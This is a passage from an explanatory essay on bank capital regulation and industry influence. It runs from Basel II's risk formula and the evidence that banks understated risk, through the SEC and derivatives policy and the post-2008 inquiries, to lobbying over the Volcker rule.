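*PD* is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, and *LGD*, the loss given default, is the share of the loan the bank then fails to recover. *R* is the correlation, which measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move with the economy. *N* gives the cumulative probability at a point on the bell curve, and *G*, its inverse, turns a probability back into a point on the curve. The number 0.999 stands for the thousand-year event.

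A bank might put the risk of default on a mortgage at 1 percent, and it would lose 25 percent of the loan if the borrower defaulted. The Committee fixed the correlation at 0.15 for all mortgages.

1. *G*(0.01) is −2.33. This is how far the borrower's finances would have to fall, in standard deviations, to cause a default in an ordinary year.
2. The terrible year adds √0.15 × 3.09, or 1.20, which brings the total to −1.13. Dividing by √0.85 gives −1.23.
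3. *N*(−1.23) is about 0.11, so in the terrible year 11 percent of such borrowers default instead of 1 percent.
4. Subtracting the expected 1 percent leaves 10 percent, and the bank loses a quarter of that. The capital requirement is 2.5 percent of the loan.

Now suppose that the bank puts the default risk at 0.5 percent and changes nothing else. In the terrible year 6.7 percent of borrowers default, and the requirement drops to 1.6 percent. The Committee's own worked examples, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), give the same results for these and other estimates:

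| Bank's estimate of default risk | Capital required | Mortgages per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | $26 |
| 1% | 2.5% | $40 |
| 0.5% | 1.6% | $64 |
| 0.25% | 0.9% | $106 |
| Basel I, whatever the estimate | 4% | $25 |

The difference between a 1 percent and a 0.5 percent risk of default is one borrower in 200 per year, which a bank could easily miss in a few good years of records. Yet using the lower estimate lets the bank lend 60 percent more on the same capital. If the true risk is 1 percent, then according to the formula, losses large enough to use up the bank's buffer would come about once in 140 years instead of once in a thousand.

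The Committee set the confidence level as high as 99.9 percent partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates. That allowance is sensible if the errors are as likely to overstate risk as to understate it, but it helps less if a bank gains only from understating risk.

Supervisors set the correlation, but they relied partly on banks' own figures. For mortgages and other consumer loans, the Committee worked backwards to the correlation from the capital that large international banks thought they needed and from supervisors' records of past losses. The choice of correlation matters as much here as it did in the rating agencies' models. With a correlation of 0.30, the mortgage with a 1 percent default risk would need about 5.4 percent capital, more than Basel I required.

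The formula also allows for only one cause of loans going bad together, the state of the whole economy. The Committee wanted the capital required for a loan to depend only on that loan, because a rule that considered the bank's other assets would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. A bank that lends almost entirely against houses in one country therefore faces the same requirement per loan as a bank with loans across the world, unless its supervisor demands more.

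Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, came close to being that bank. Its risk-weighted assets almost halved when it moved to the advanced method in June 2007. In July it raised its dividend, and its chief executive later explained that completing the Basel II process had left it with surplus capital to return to shareholders. When it collapsed soon afterwards, it complied with Basel II and had capital worth about 2 percent of its assets. Lall goes further, arguing that banks everywhere began changing their strategies as soon as the Committee published the accord in 2004, which would make Basel II a cause of the crisis. A banker told him this, but his main statistical evidence is that mortgage lending and securitisation grew quickly after 2004, and they would probably have done so anyway because interest rates were low and house prices were rising.

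### What German banks reported

It is hard to know whether banks deliberately underestimated risk, because an optimistic forecast looks the same as an honest one until the loans go bad. Behn and colleagues found a way to tell them apart using data on 1,603 German banks, 45 of which chose the model-based method when Basel II took effect in 2007. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it, which took years, so these banks had some loans under their own models and others still under fixed weights. The banks estimated default risk for both groups, but the estimates affected how much capital they needed only for the first group.

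The study used the German central bank's register of loans of €1.5 million or more, from 2008 to 2012. Two banks that lend to the same company in the same year should report roughly the same default risk, since that risk depends on the borrower, but their reports differed. The reported risk was 22 to 29 percent lower when the loan was under the model-based method than when it was under fixed weights, enough to cut the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

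Banks underestimated defaults on the loans under their own models. They reported an average default risk of 1.8 percent for these loans, but between 2.1 and 3.0 percent defaulted each year. For the loans still under fixed weights, the average estimate was 2.6 percent, and between 1.9 and 2.6 percent defaulted. If the banks had used the actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the models, an increase of 76 percent.

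An unexpected recession doesn't explain the underreporting, because the same recession hit both groups of loans. Supervisors also approved the best models first, and these should have been more accurate. The most damaging evidence is the interest the banks charged. It averaged 8.8 percent on the loans under the models and 7.9 percent on the others, so their loan officers seem to have known which borrowers were riskier. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower risks for the same company, and underreporting was worst for the safest-looking borrowers, where a small cut in the risk estimate saves the most capital.

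This could happen without anyone falsifying a number. Behn and colleagues found that a bank's estimate for an existing customer did not drop when the customer's loan moved to the new method. The gap came from new lending. Loans that banks made in the year after the reform turned out worse, relative to the estimates, than loans they had made in the year before. The researchers compare this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have something to gain from it. Models that had predicted defaults well became less reliable once banks' capital depended on them.

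The lower requirements also led the banks that adopted the models to increase their lending by about 9 percent relative to the banks that did not. Only the largest banks could afford the models, so the reform moved business towards the institutions whose failure would do the most damage. The study does not settle whether companies gained more from the extra credit than the public lost in safety. Its data begin in 2008 and cover loans to German companies, so they show how banks respond to such a rule but cannot show that the rule caused the crisis.

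### Trading risk

Banks had been using their own models for trading much longer. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard method for measuring the risk that bonds, currencies and other traded assets would fall in price. The IIF objected that this ignored the more sophisticated models banks already had. In 1995 the Committee agreed to let banks use those models, although its own test had shown that different banks' models produced quite different capital requirements for the same portfolio. The models estimate value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. In early 1999 the American bank Bankers Trust reported that its losses had exceeded this figure on five days in one quarter.

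Trading models are easier to check than loan models because the results come in daily. Over a year of about 250 trading days, a bank's losses should exceed its estimate on two or three days. Under the Basel rules, a bank that exceeds its estimate five or more times faces a higher capital requirement. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng used the same count in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). They found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its estimates substantially more often in the following quarter. The pattern was strongest at banks with large trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when supervisors most need reliable estimates. So banks underreported their risk even where supervisors could check the estimates against daily results.

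### The SEC's programme for investment banks

Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley were not commercial banks, so no banking agency set capital requirements for them as a whole. The SEC regulated each group's stockbroking companies but not its parent company. A 2002 European directive required any foreign financial group active in the European Union to have a supervisor for the entire group, either at home or in Europe. The five firms preferred to be supervised by the SEC.

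The programme that the SEC adopted in April 2004 was voluntary. Under the old rule, a broker deducted a fixed percentage from the value of each kind of security it owned before counting its capital. The programme let the five firms calculate these deductions with their own models, and the SEC expected the deductions to shrink by about 40 percent. In return, each firm's parent company let the SEC inspect its books and reported a capital ratio calculated by the Basel method. The broker also had to warn the SEC if its capital before deductions fell below $5 billion.

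The public had a chance to comment. The New York Times reported in October 2008 that one opponent, a software consultant in Indiana, had sent a two-page letter warning that such models had failed in earlier market turmoil, but had never received a reply. According to the paper, the SEC assigned seven people to examine the parent companies of the five groups, which together had more than $4 trillion in assets.

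The same article helped to spread a false claim, since repeated by many economists and journalists, that the SEC had limited the firms' debts to 12 times their capital and that scrapping this limit in 2004 let Bear Stearns reach 33 times. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, traced the story in a 2012 review of twenty-one books about the crisis and used it to warn how quickly people accept an appealing explanation as fact. The old rule did cap brokers' debts at 15 times their capital, with an early warning at 12, but large brokers had long used an alternative test that compared their capital with what their customers owed them. Both tests applied to the broker, while the figure of 33 was for the whole group, whose borrowing the SEC had never limited.

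The firms' actual borrowing does not fit the story either. Leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, did rise at the investment banks after 2004, but several of them had been more highly leveraged in 1998 than they were in 2006, according to figures published in 2009 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The SEC extended its supervision to companies that had escaped it, under a programme that relied on the companies' own models and had no simple cap on borrowing as a backstop. The myth that it removed a good rule at the industry's request therefore misleads anyone trying to draw a lesson from the episode. In September 2008 the SEC's inspector general reported that Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital requirements up to its collapse. SEC staff had noticed the firm's high leverage and its concentration in mortgage securities, but had done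 little to make it reduce either. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that month and called it a failure.

### The derivatives law of 2000

The industry wanted privately traded derivatives left unregulated. Futures, the older kind of derivative, trade on exchanges, which require each side to put up money against possible losses. In the 1980s banks began selling swaps and other contracts directly to customers and to each other, on terms that only the two parties knew. American law banned trading futures off an exchange, and nobody was certain whether a court would treat a swap as a future. If it did, the contract might be void. In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, exempted most swaps from its rules.

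In 1995 six large Wall Street dealers, with the SEC's encouragement, published a framework for voluntary oversight, in which they promised to manage their risks well and report on them.

Brooksley Born, a lawyer who became chair of the CFTC in 1996, doubted that this was enough. In May 1998 the CFTC published a paper asking whether the market needed rules in areas such as record-keeping, disclosure and capital. The CFTC proposed no rules and said any change would apply only to future contracts. The same day, Treasury secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt said they had "grave concerns" about the paper. They argued that merely raising the question cast doubt on the legality of contracts worth trillions of dollars, and asked Congress to stop Born.

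The dealers' objections also reached Born through the government. Michael Greenberger, a senior member of her staff, recalled that Lawrence Summers, then Rubin's deputy, telephoned her to say that thirteen bankers were in his office and that they expected her plan to cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War. This is one side's recollection, but the dealers' trade association, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, campaigned openly against the CFTC's paper and for a law that would settle the matter.

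That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous positions in derivatives, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought its creditors together, and fourteen of them put in $3.6 billion because they feared what a sudden failure would do to everyone else. Born saw this as proof of her point, since no regulator had known how large the fund's positions were. Congress nevertheless barred the CFTC for six months from acting. Born left office in June 1999. That November, Greenspan, Levitt, Summers and her successor recommended that Congress permanently exempt swaps between large, sophisticated parties.

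The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, passed in December 2000 as part of a large end-of-session spending bill, took over-the-counter derivatives out of the CFTC's jurisdiction and barred the SEC from requiring dealers to register or report them. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have made some of these contracts unenforceable. The Chicago futures exchanges competed with the swap dealers and might have fought the exemption, but the act gave them lighter regulation too, along with permission to trade futures on single company shares. This fits Young's finding about Basel that a lobby does best when other businesses have no reason to oppose it.

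The dealers worked for the law and profited from it, but it is less clear that they changed anybody's mind. Greenspan had believed for decades that private parties with their own money at stake would police each other better than a government could, and the worry about void contracts was reasonable. Robert Jenkins, a former bank trader who wrote the foreword to the collection edited by Pagliari, describes a theology of the time, in which markets disciplined themselves and some supervisors thought of banks as clients. The strongest reason to think the dealers got more than the public interest required is that a narrower law could have removed the legal doubt and still made dealers report their positions or set money aside.

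According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the face value of privately traded derivatives worldwide grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, and most of these contracts were swaps of interest payments, which caused little trouble. The dangerous ones were credit default swaps, in which the seller promises to pay if a bond or loan defaults. AIG sold this protection on nearly $80 billion of the top tranches of CDOs. An insurer selling ordinary policies must keep reserves against claims, but AIG did not have to put up any money when it sold the swaps. It had promised to hand over collateral if the tranches lost value or if its own credit rating fell, and by September 2008 both had happened. The Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal supervisor for the whole AIG group, already had the legal power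 to ask about the swaps.

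## 2008 to 2011: what the inquiries blamed, and how much industry influence explains

Other supervisors besides AIG's also left their powers unused. Between 2008 and 2011, officials and legislators in the United States and Britain tried to explain why regulators had let financial firms take such risks. Most of them concluded that the regulators had trusted the firms too much. They disagreed about how much the industry's lobbying had produced that trust, and how much it mattered compared with cheap credit and government housing policy.

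### What the regulators admitted

On 23 October 2008 Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve for more than eighteen years, testified before a US House committee. In his written statement, *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan* (2008), he wrote that people who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders, himself especially, were in a state of "shocked disbelief". Under questioning, he said he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest made them the best protectors of their own shareholders, and that he had found "a flaw" in his model of how the world works (Washington Times, 2008).

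Greenspan admitted only that he had been partly wrong, and said that derivatives other than credit default swaps were working well. He blamed risk models that relied on two decades of good years, and wanted firms that sold pooled loans to keep a meaningful share of them. He still believed that bank loan officers knew far more about their borrowers than the Fed's best examiners did. The German loan data suggest he was right, since the banks charged more interest on the loans whose risk they understated to their supervisors. But he wrongly assumed that a bank that understood a risk would also guard against it.

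A month earlier, Christopher Cox had explained why he was closing the SEC's programme for investment banks. He wrote in the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". The banks could leave the programme whenever they liked, and Congress had given no agency legal authority over their parent companies.

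This explanation put much of the blame on Congress, but the SEC had not been asking Congress for help. In *An Autopsy of the U.S. Financial System* (2010), the economist Ross Levine quotes testimony from April 2007 in which an SEC deputy director objected to a bill that would have added another layer of oversight, because the SEC already had a "successful" programme. The banks were also less likely to leave than Cox implied, since they had joined partly to avoid supervision by European regulators.

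Britain's bank supervisor at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), reviewed its own record in the *Turner Review* of March 2009. The FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, called the common description of British supervision as "light touch" something of a caricature, because the FSA had clear rules and enforced them. But he accepted that it had believed that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's managers could judge its risks better than any regulator. Supervisors therefore checked whether a bank had the right procedures and seldom asked whether its business was sound. When they vetted people for senior jobs, they looked for past dishonesty and left the bank to judge competence. Much of their work on bank safety went into Basel II, which occupied skilled staff at the FSA and the banks, and they paid too little attention to the danger that a bank's lenders might suddenly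 withdraw their money.

Politicians had encouraged this. The Independent reported that Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, told members of Parliament that politicians had generally asked why the FSA was looking at banks' strategies at all and whether it could be more "light touch".

Turner's comparison of countries suggests that closer supervision would not have been enough. More than 30 examiners from one American agency worked inside a bank the size of Citibank, and two other agencies sent more. Even after reforms that the FSA had begun before Turner arrived, a big British bank would have 10 to 20 supervisors, none of them permanently on site. Yet the American system did no better at preventing failures. Canada supervised its banks much as Britain did and came through well. Turner thought the reasons might include a cap on banks' total borrowing and a rule that home buyers with a deposit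 below 20 percent needed government-backed insurance. Neither rule depended on a bank's own estimate of its risks. Only about 2.5 percent of the Canadian mortgage market was subprime, against about 20 percent of new American mortgages at the peak. Turner also counted Spain, which supervised its banks closely, as a success, but Spain's savings banks collapsed a few years later and the country needed European money to rescue them.

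### What the American inquiries found

In its January 2011 report, the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. They blamed, among other things, more than thirty years of deregulation and reliance on self-regulation, which the industry had pushed hard for. They called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", because banks could not have sold the mortgage securities without the agencies' approval.

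The financial industry spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying and $1 billion on campaign contributions in the decade before the crisis, according to the Commission's figures, which Worth's *Lessons from the Fall* repeats. These totals cover every kind of financial firm and every issue, including tax. They indicate how much attention the industry could buy, but they don't show which rules would have been different without the money.

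The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission rejected the claim that regulators had lacked power. It said the SEC could have required more capital from the investment banks, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could have restrained Citigroup, and the Federal Reserve could have set standards for mortgages. Where regulators lacked authority, it added, they could have asked for it. Firms could also choose their regulator, which the majority described as a race to the weakest supervisor. Countrywide, the country's biggest mortgage lender, moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007.

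The other big American inquiry, led by Senators Carl Levin, a Democrat, and Tom Coburn, a Republican, examined how that office supervised Washington Mutual. The $300 billion savings bank collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in US history. The facts below come from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). High-risk loans grew from 19 percent of the bank's new lending in 2003 to 55 percent in 2006, although its own executives thought the housing market was in a bubble. Over five years the office's examiners recorded nearly 500 serious deficiencies at the bank, but the office did not consider formal action until the bank began losing large sums in 2008. When the FDIC, which would have to pay depositors if the bank failed, wanted tougher action, the office refused and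 obstructed the FDIC's own oversight.

Washington Mutual's fees supplied 15 percent of the Office of Thrift Supervision's budget. The office's director called the bank a "constituent" and was apologetic when he told its chief executive that the office would finally act. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) describes the Senate investigation's findings as regulatory capture, and they fit that term better than most of what people called capture after the crisis. The examiners' records show what the public interest required, but the office did something else. The bank did not need to write a rule to get this treatment, because the office depended on its fees. But the senators chose Washington Mutual because it failed so badly, so the case cannot show how often regulators behaved this way.

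### The dissents

American Banker's *Bipartisan Report Criticizes Regulators for Crisis Failure, Recommends Stronger Oversight* noted that Levin and Coburn agreed on their findings, while the Commission split along party lines. All six Democrats on the Commission endorsed its report. Three Republicans wrote a joint dissent and the fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, wrote his own, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*.

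Wallison blamed government housing policy. Since the 1990s, the Department of Housing and Urban Development had set targets for how many loans to lower-income people Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac should buy or guarantee. Wallison argued that these targets drove down lending standards until, by 2008, about 27 million mortgages, half the country's total, were subprime or otherwise risky. If he was right, government demand for bad loans caused the crisis, and weak regulation of Wall Street was secondary.

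The majority replied that Fannie and Freddie had followed Wall Street into risky lending and did not buy most of the subprime securities. Their loans also performed much better. Among borrowers with similarly low credit scores, 6.2 percent of Fannie's and Freddie's loans were seriously delinquent at the end of 2008, against 28.3 percent of those that other firms had turned into securities. Wallison would struggle to answer that comparison, because his count of 27 million puts loans with very different default rates in one category. In the U.S. Congress record of the October 2008 hearing, Greenspan and Cox both described the two companies as a significant cause but not the primary one.

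Wallison's account still leaves room for industry influence, because Fannie and Freddie were private companies with a formidable lobby. John Snow, a former Treasury secretary, recalled "ferocious opposition" when he tried to get them a stronger regulator. At the same hearing, a Republican congressman said the two companies had spent $178 million on lobbying in ten years. In 2005 the House passed a bill to regulate them more strictly, but the Senate never voted on it.

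The joint dissent by Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas is a more serious challenge to the Commission's view. They complained that the majority's conclusion "largely ignores the global nature of the crisis", RTTNews reported. Credit had become cheap across much of the world, and Britain, Ireland and Spain had their own housing booms. Large banks failed in Iceland, Germany and Britain under different regulators, some of them stricter. Lobbying in Washington cannot explain why a bank failed in Iceland.

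The dissent is convincing about where the money came from, but it explains less well why some countries' banks coped with the same conditions much better than others. Canada had access to the same cheap credit and did not develop a large subprime market. The foreign failures weren't fully independent of American policy, since European banks had bought American mortgage securities rated by the same three agencies. A worldwide boom and weak rules may both have been necessary for a crisis on this scale. If so, the size of the boom does little to explain how the rules came to be weak.

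### The lenders that lobbied

In *A Fistful of Dollars*, three economists at the International Monetary Fund, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011), tested whether lobbying was associated with reckless lending. They followed almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas, using public records that American law requires lenders to file and that cover about 90 percent of mortgage lending. They identified lobbying on mortgage lending and securities rules from the public reports that companies and lobbyists must file on how much they spend and on which issues. They then compared lenders that had lobbied more on these issues with lenders that had lobbied less or not at all.

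Between 2000 and 2007, lenders that lobbied more made larger mortgages relative to borrowers' incomes, increased their lending faster, and sold off a faster-growing share of their loans. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in the areas where these lenders had grown fastest. The lenders' shares did unusually badly when Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed, and unusually well when the government announced its bailout. They were also more likely to receive bailout money. An earlier draft by Igan and colleagues reports that sixteen of the twenty lenders that spent the most on lobbying received government funds, and that lenders that had lobbied on mortgage issues got almost 60 percent of the total. Size probably explains part of this, because the biggest banks could afford lobbyists and also needed the most money.

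It is hard to tell from this whether lobbying made lenders riskier or risky lenders had more reason to lobby. A company that specialises in lending to people with poor credit has the most to lose from a law against predatory lending, so it would spend more to stop one even if its lobbying achieved nothing. To try to separate these explanations, Igan and colleagues compared each lender with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between firms. They also checked lobbying on unrelated financial issues and found that it was not associated with riskier mortgages. Finally, they used the distance from a lender's headquarters to Washington, which makes lobbying more expensive but should not otherwise affect lending. That last assumption is doubtful, since many of the largest subprime lenders were based in southern California for reasons unrelated to lobbying costs. The researchers warn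 against reading their results as cause and effect.

The study gives even less evidence about why the lenders lobbied. Some may have believed that their loans were safe and wanted to tell legislators so, in which case restricting lobbying would deprive the government of information. Others may have wanted short-term profits or a better chance of rescue. The researchers changed their judgment between drafts. In 2010 they saw some evidence that lenders were not lobbying only for favours, while in 2011 they saw evidence that lenders were not lobbying only to supply information, but not enough to establish that they were seeking favours.

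The study also does not show that the lobbying changed the law. The researchers point out that 93 percent of the bills to tighten regulation between 1999 and 2006 never became law, but more than nine in ten bills of any kind fail in Congress. Their better evidence is that two laws encouraging easier mortgage lending passed, in 2000 and 2003, though promoting home ownership was popular with both parties.

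### Bad rules, unused powers and missing rules

Levine thinks the usual explanations understate the regulators' responsibility. He examined five policies between 1996 and 2006, a calm decade in which officials had time to notice the effects of their decisions and correct them. He concluded that they noticed the effects but kept the policies.

Levine's best example is a Federal Reserve decision of 1996. If a bank bought a credit default swap to insure its loans, the Fed let it hold less capital, because the seller would cover any loss. A bank with $10 billion of commercial loans could cut its capital against them from about $800 million to less than $200 million. The policy made sense if the seller could pay. By 2007 the largest American banks had bought $7.9 trillion of this protection. AIG, a leading seller, had about $500 billion of these commitments and about $100 billion of capital, which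 also had to support its insurance business. In 2004 Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, worried that regulators knew too little about the swaps and who would have to pay on them. His concern led banks to improve their record-keeping, but the Fed didn't change the capital rule. By 2006, Levine writes, the Fed also knew that AIG was becoming fragile.

Ignored warnings are easy to find after a disaster, and Levine does not count the warnings that proved wrong. Greenspan told the House committee that a regulator whose forecasts are right 60 percent of the time is doing exceptionally well. Levine would reply that nobody had to forecast the crash. Before giving banks credit for buying protection, the Fed only had to ask whether the sellers could pay. Levine draws on other people's books and reports and doesn't estimate how much damage the policy did, so his case is stronger on what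 officials knew than on the harm their inaction caused.

The Fed's authority over mortgages is the clearest example of a power left unused. A 1994 law let the Fed ban unfair mortgage practices by any lender, including companies that no federal agency examined. Around 2000 Edward Gramlich, one of the Fed's governors, raised predatory lending with Greenspan. Greenspan said he doubted a crackdown would succeed. At the 2008 hearing he added that he had expected a subcommittee to propose something if the problem was serious enough, and that he had voted for virtually every regulation that came before the board. Henry Waxman, the committee's chairman, answered that Greenspan couldn't vote on rules he had never put before the board. The Fed widened its definition of high-cost loans in 2001, but lenders adjusted their rates and fees to stay just outside it. The Fed didn't adopt broad mortgage rules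 until July 2008, when subprime lending had almost stopped.

Industry influence explains some of these failures much better than others. The explanation is most convincing for bad rules such as Basel II's low capital requirement for AAA securities, where the record shows what the banks asked for and when the Committee agreed. Industry influence also helps explain missing rules, including the lack of oversight for derivatives and the weak regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because the companies openly fought to keep things as they were. They worked mainly through legislators, so barring them from an agency's drafting sessions would have made little difference.

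The evidence that industry influence explains unused powers is more mixed. The Office of Thrift Supervision depended on Washington Mutual's fees, which is a form of industry influence. But Greenspan had held his views for decades before any mortgage lender lobbied him, and no one has shown that lobbying kept the Fed from acting on mortgages. Kwak's "cultural capture" could explain his inaction, but so could sincere belief, and the two would look the same from outside. Either way, the Fed already had the legal authority it needed, so a better-written law would not have been enough.

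### Proposals for an independent counterweight

Levine and his co-authors James Barth and Gerard Caprio concluded in *Guardians of Finance* (2012) that if regulators knew the dangers and did nothing, giving them more power will not help much. They proposed a new body called the Sentinel, which would have no power over banks. Its experts, independent of both the industry and short-term politics, would have the right to demand any information from the regulators and a duty to report regularly to the legislature and the public on whether the regulators' policies were working.

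Saule Omarova, then a law professor at the University of North Carolina, proposed a similar body, the Public Interest Council, at about the same time. It would consist mainly of academics and others with no ties to banks or regulators, and it would represent the public's interest in financial stability whenever agencies made rules. The Council could collect data, investigate, publish its findings and advise Congress, but not make rules. Omarova wanted a third party in the discussions between banks and regulators. Robert Jenkins, in his foreword to the collection edited by Pagliari, describes what can happen without one. During the panic of 2008, he watched bankers walk into Downing Street to advise the British government on a problem they had largely created, with almost nobody there to offer a different view.

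Publicity may not be enough to make either proposal work. Brooksley Born published her doubts about derivatives in 1998 as head of a government agency, and Congress stopped her from acting on them. A standing body with access to the regulators' files would have had better evidence than she did and been harder for Congress to silence, but it would still have needed someone to heed its warnings during a boom. Jeffrey Manns argues in *The Reciprocal Oversight Problem* that governments have their own reasons to ignore such warnings. A boom raises tax revenue as well as profits, so rating agencies and the governments that oversee them both gain from understating risk. He proposed bringing the users of ratings into a body that would oversee the rating agencies.

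Congress created neither the Sentinel nor the Council. The Dodd-Frank Act, which it had passed in July 2010, set up a different council to watch for threats to the whole financial system, made up mostly of the heads of the existing regulators. The law also created an Office of Financial Research, which can demand data from firms. But the office studies markets and does not judge regulators, and it belongs to the Treasury, which cut its staff by about a third during Donald Trump's first term. President Biden nominated Omarova in 2021 to run the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. She withdrew that December after the banking lobby and senators of both parties opposed her, mostly over her other proposals.

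Britain went a little further. Turner had recommended inviting outside academics to argue against the conventional wisdom, and in 2011 the Bank of England set up a Financial Policy Committee that included members from outside the Bank. One of them, Jenkins, had spent sixteen years running bank trading rooms and eighteen managing investment firms. He used his position to argue against the banks' claim that higher capital requirements would hold back the economy.

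## Banks and the rules written after the crisis, 2010 to 2026

The Dodd-Frank Act ran to 848 pages and still left most of the hard choices to federal agencies. Congress's research service counted 330 provisions that required or allowed an agency to write rules, a figure Krawiec (2013) cites in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*. When Congress banned a practice, an agency still had to decide which trades the ban covered. Banks that had lost a vote in Congress could therefore reopen the question at the agencies, with far fewer people watching. The agencies' work took years, depended on technical definitions, and began just as most voters stopped paying attention.

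### Who met the agencies about the Volcker rule

The Volcker rule, named after former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, bans banks from trading for their own profit and limits their stakes in hedge funds. Its supporters argued that a bank with insured deposits should not gamble, since the public covers the losses. The act still let banks make markets, which means buying securities from customers and holding them until other customers want them. It also let banks hedge, or take positions to offset risks they already carried. But a bank with $200 million of a company's bonds could be holding them to sell to customers or betting that the price will rise, and the bonds look the same either way. Five agencies had to write a test to distinguish the two.

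American agencies do not have to disclose whom they talk to before they publish a draft rule, but several chose to after Dodd-Frank. Krawiec, a law professor, reviewed their logs from July 2010, when the president signed the act, to October 2011, when the draft rule appeared.

| Who met the agencies about the Volcker rule | Meetings |
|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | 351 |
| Law firms representing them | 35 |
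| Financial trade associations, lobbyists and advisers | 32 |
| Public-interest, labour and research groups | 19 |
| Volcker, the rule's two Senate sponsors, and their staffs | 12 |

The industry's side accounts for 93 percent of the total. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 meetings, while everyone who might have argued the other way had 31 combined. The counts are a little rough, because Krawiec counted a joint meeting once for each organisation in the room, so four labour unions that visited the SEC together appear as four meetings. Access also differed in quality. In March 2011 the chief executive of Goldman Sachs had a meeting with the SEC's chairman and two of her senior staff to himself, while nearly all the unions and campaign groups attended jointly.

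A council of regulators asked for views on the rule in late 2010 and received about 8,000 letters. Nearly all came from the public, but 7,316 were versions of one form letter that three campaign groups had organised. Private citizens wrote another 515 letters in their own words. These averaged 86 words, and one consisted only of the word "regulate". The securities industry's main trade association sent 19,500 words. Many citizens wanted bankers jailed, but their letters did not help the agencies distinguish the securities a market-maker holds to serve customers from a speculative bet.

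A review in the online law journal Jotwell counts Krawiec's study among those that find the comment process systematically biased towards regulated firms. But Krawiec measured only attempts to influence the rule and left for later work whether they succeeded, and banks did have the most reason to ask what the rule would mean for them. Her more telling finding is that nobody with money argued against the banks. Hedge funds also asked for a narrow rule because they wanted banks to keep investing in them, though they might have welcomed a law that took trading away from their competitors. Big investors, whom the rule was supposed to protect from banks trading against their own customers, hardly took part. Young found that lobbying is most likely to work when an industry is united.

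### How the exemptions grew

Volcker's idea began as a three-page letter to the president, James Stewart wrote in the New York Times in October 2011. It took up ten pages of the act. By then, senators had let banks put up to 3 percent of their capital into hedge funds and private equity funds to win the vote of Scott Brown, a Massachusetts Republican. The agencies' draft rule was 298 pages long and asked the public nearly 400 questions. Public Citizen (2011), one of the groups behind the form letter, complained that the draft drew too few bright lines between market-making and the trading that Congress had banned. The final version, in December 2013, was almost a thousand pages long with its explanatory text.

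The rule's length is poor evidence that it was weak, though, since many of those pages set conditions on the exemptions. The best-known change between the draft and the final rule went against the banks. JPMorgan had lobbied for permission to hedge the risks of a whole portfolio, and the draft allowed it. In May 2012 the bank disclosed that traders in London had lost at least $2 billion on positions it had described as portfolio hedges, and the losses later passed $6 billion. The final rule allowed only hedges against specific, identifiable risks. Without the scandal, the looser wording might well have survived.

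The industry was also right about a real mistake in the final rule, one that no form letter would have caught. Many small banks owned pools of trust-preferred securities, long-term debt that other small banks had issued to raise capital. Another part of Dodd-Frank had deliberately spared these securities, but the final rule would have forced banks to sell the pools at a loss. Zions, a bank in Utah, expected to write off $387 million. The American Bankers Association sued that December, and within weeks the agencies let banks keep the pools.

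Congress exempted most banks with less than $10 billion of assets from the Volcker rule in 2018. In 2019 the agencies dropped a presumption that any position a bank held for less than 60 days was a bet, and in 2020 they let banks invest in venture capital funds. Some evidence supported the banks by then. The economists Jack Bao, Maureen O'Hara and Alex Zhou found in 2018 that company bonds had become harder to sell after a downgrade, because banks subject to the rule were less willing to buy them.

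### What a meeting was worth

Krawiec counted who turned up. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, used share prices to test whether lobbying benefited companies. If a rule is better for a company than investors had feared, the company's shares should rise within minutes of the announcement. Libgober collected 904 of the Federal Reserve's meeting logs and 7,709 comment letters, and traced 584 of the logs and 736 of the letters to publicly traded companies. He then found the exact minute the Fed announced each of 52 proposed rules and 37 final ones, and compared firms that had lobbied on a rule with similar competitors that had not.

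Firms that had met Fed staff before a proposal gained more than $4 billion in market value in the half hour after it appeared, beyond what ordinary price movements would explain, and more than $10 billion within three hours. Their closest competitors gained too, so the fairer measure is the gap between the two groups, which was between $1.5 billion and $5 billion. Written comments made much less difference, as the shares of firms that had submitted them moved almost exactly like those of their closest competitors when the Fed announced a final rule.

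Libgober also read 215 comment letters from public companies and checked the first three requests in each against the final rule. Regulators granted at least part of a request in about three-quarters of the letters, but granted all three in full in only 11, or 5 percent. Shares of firms that won something did better in the next hour than shares of firms that won nothing.

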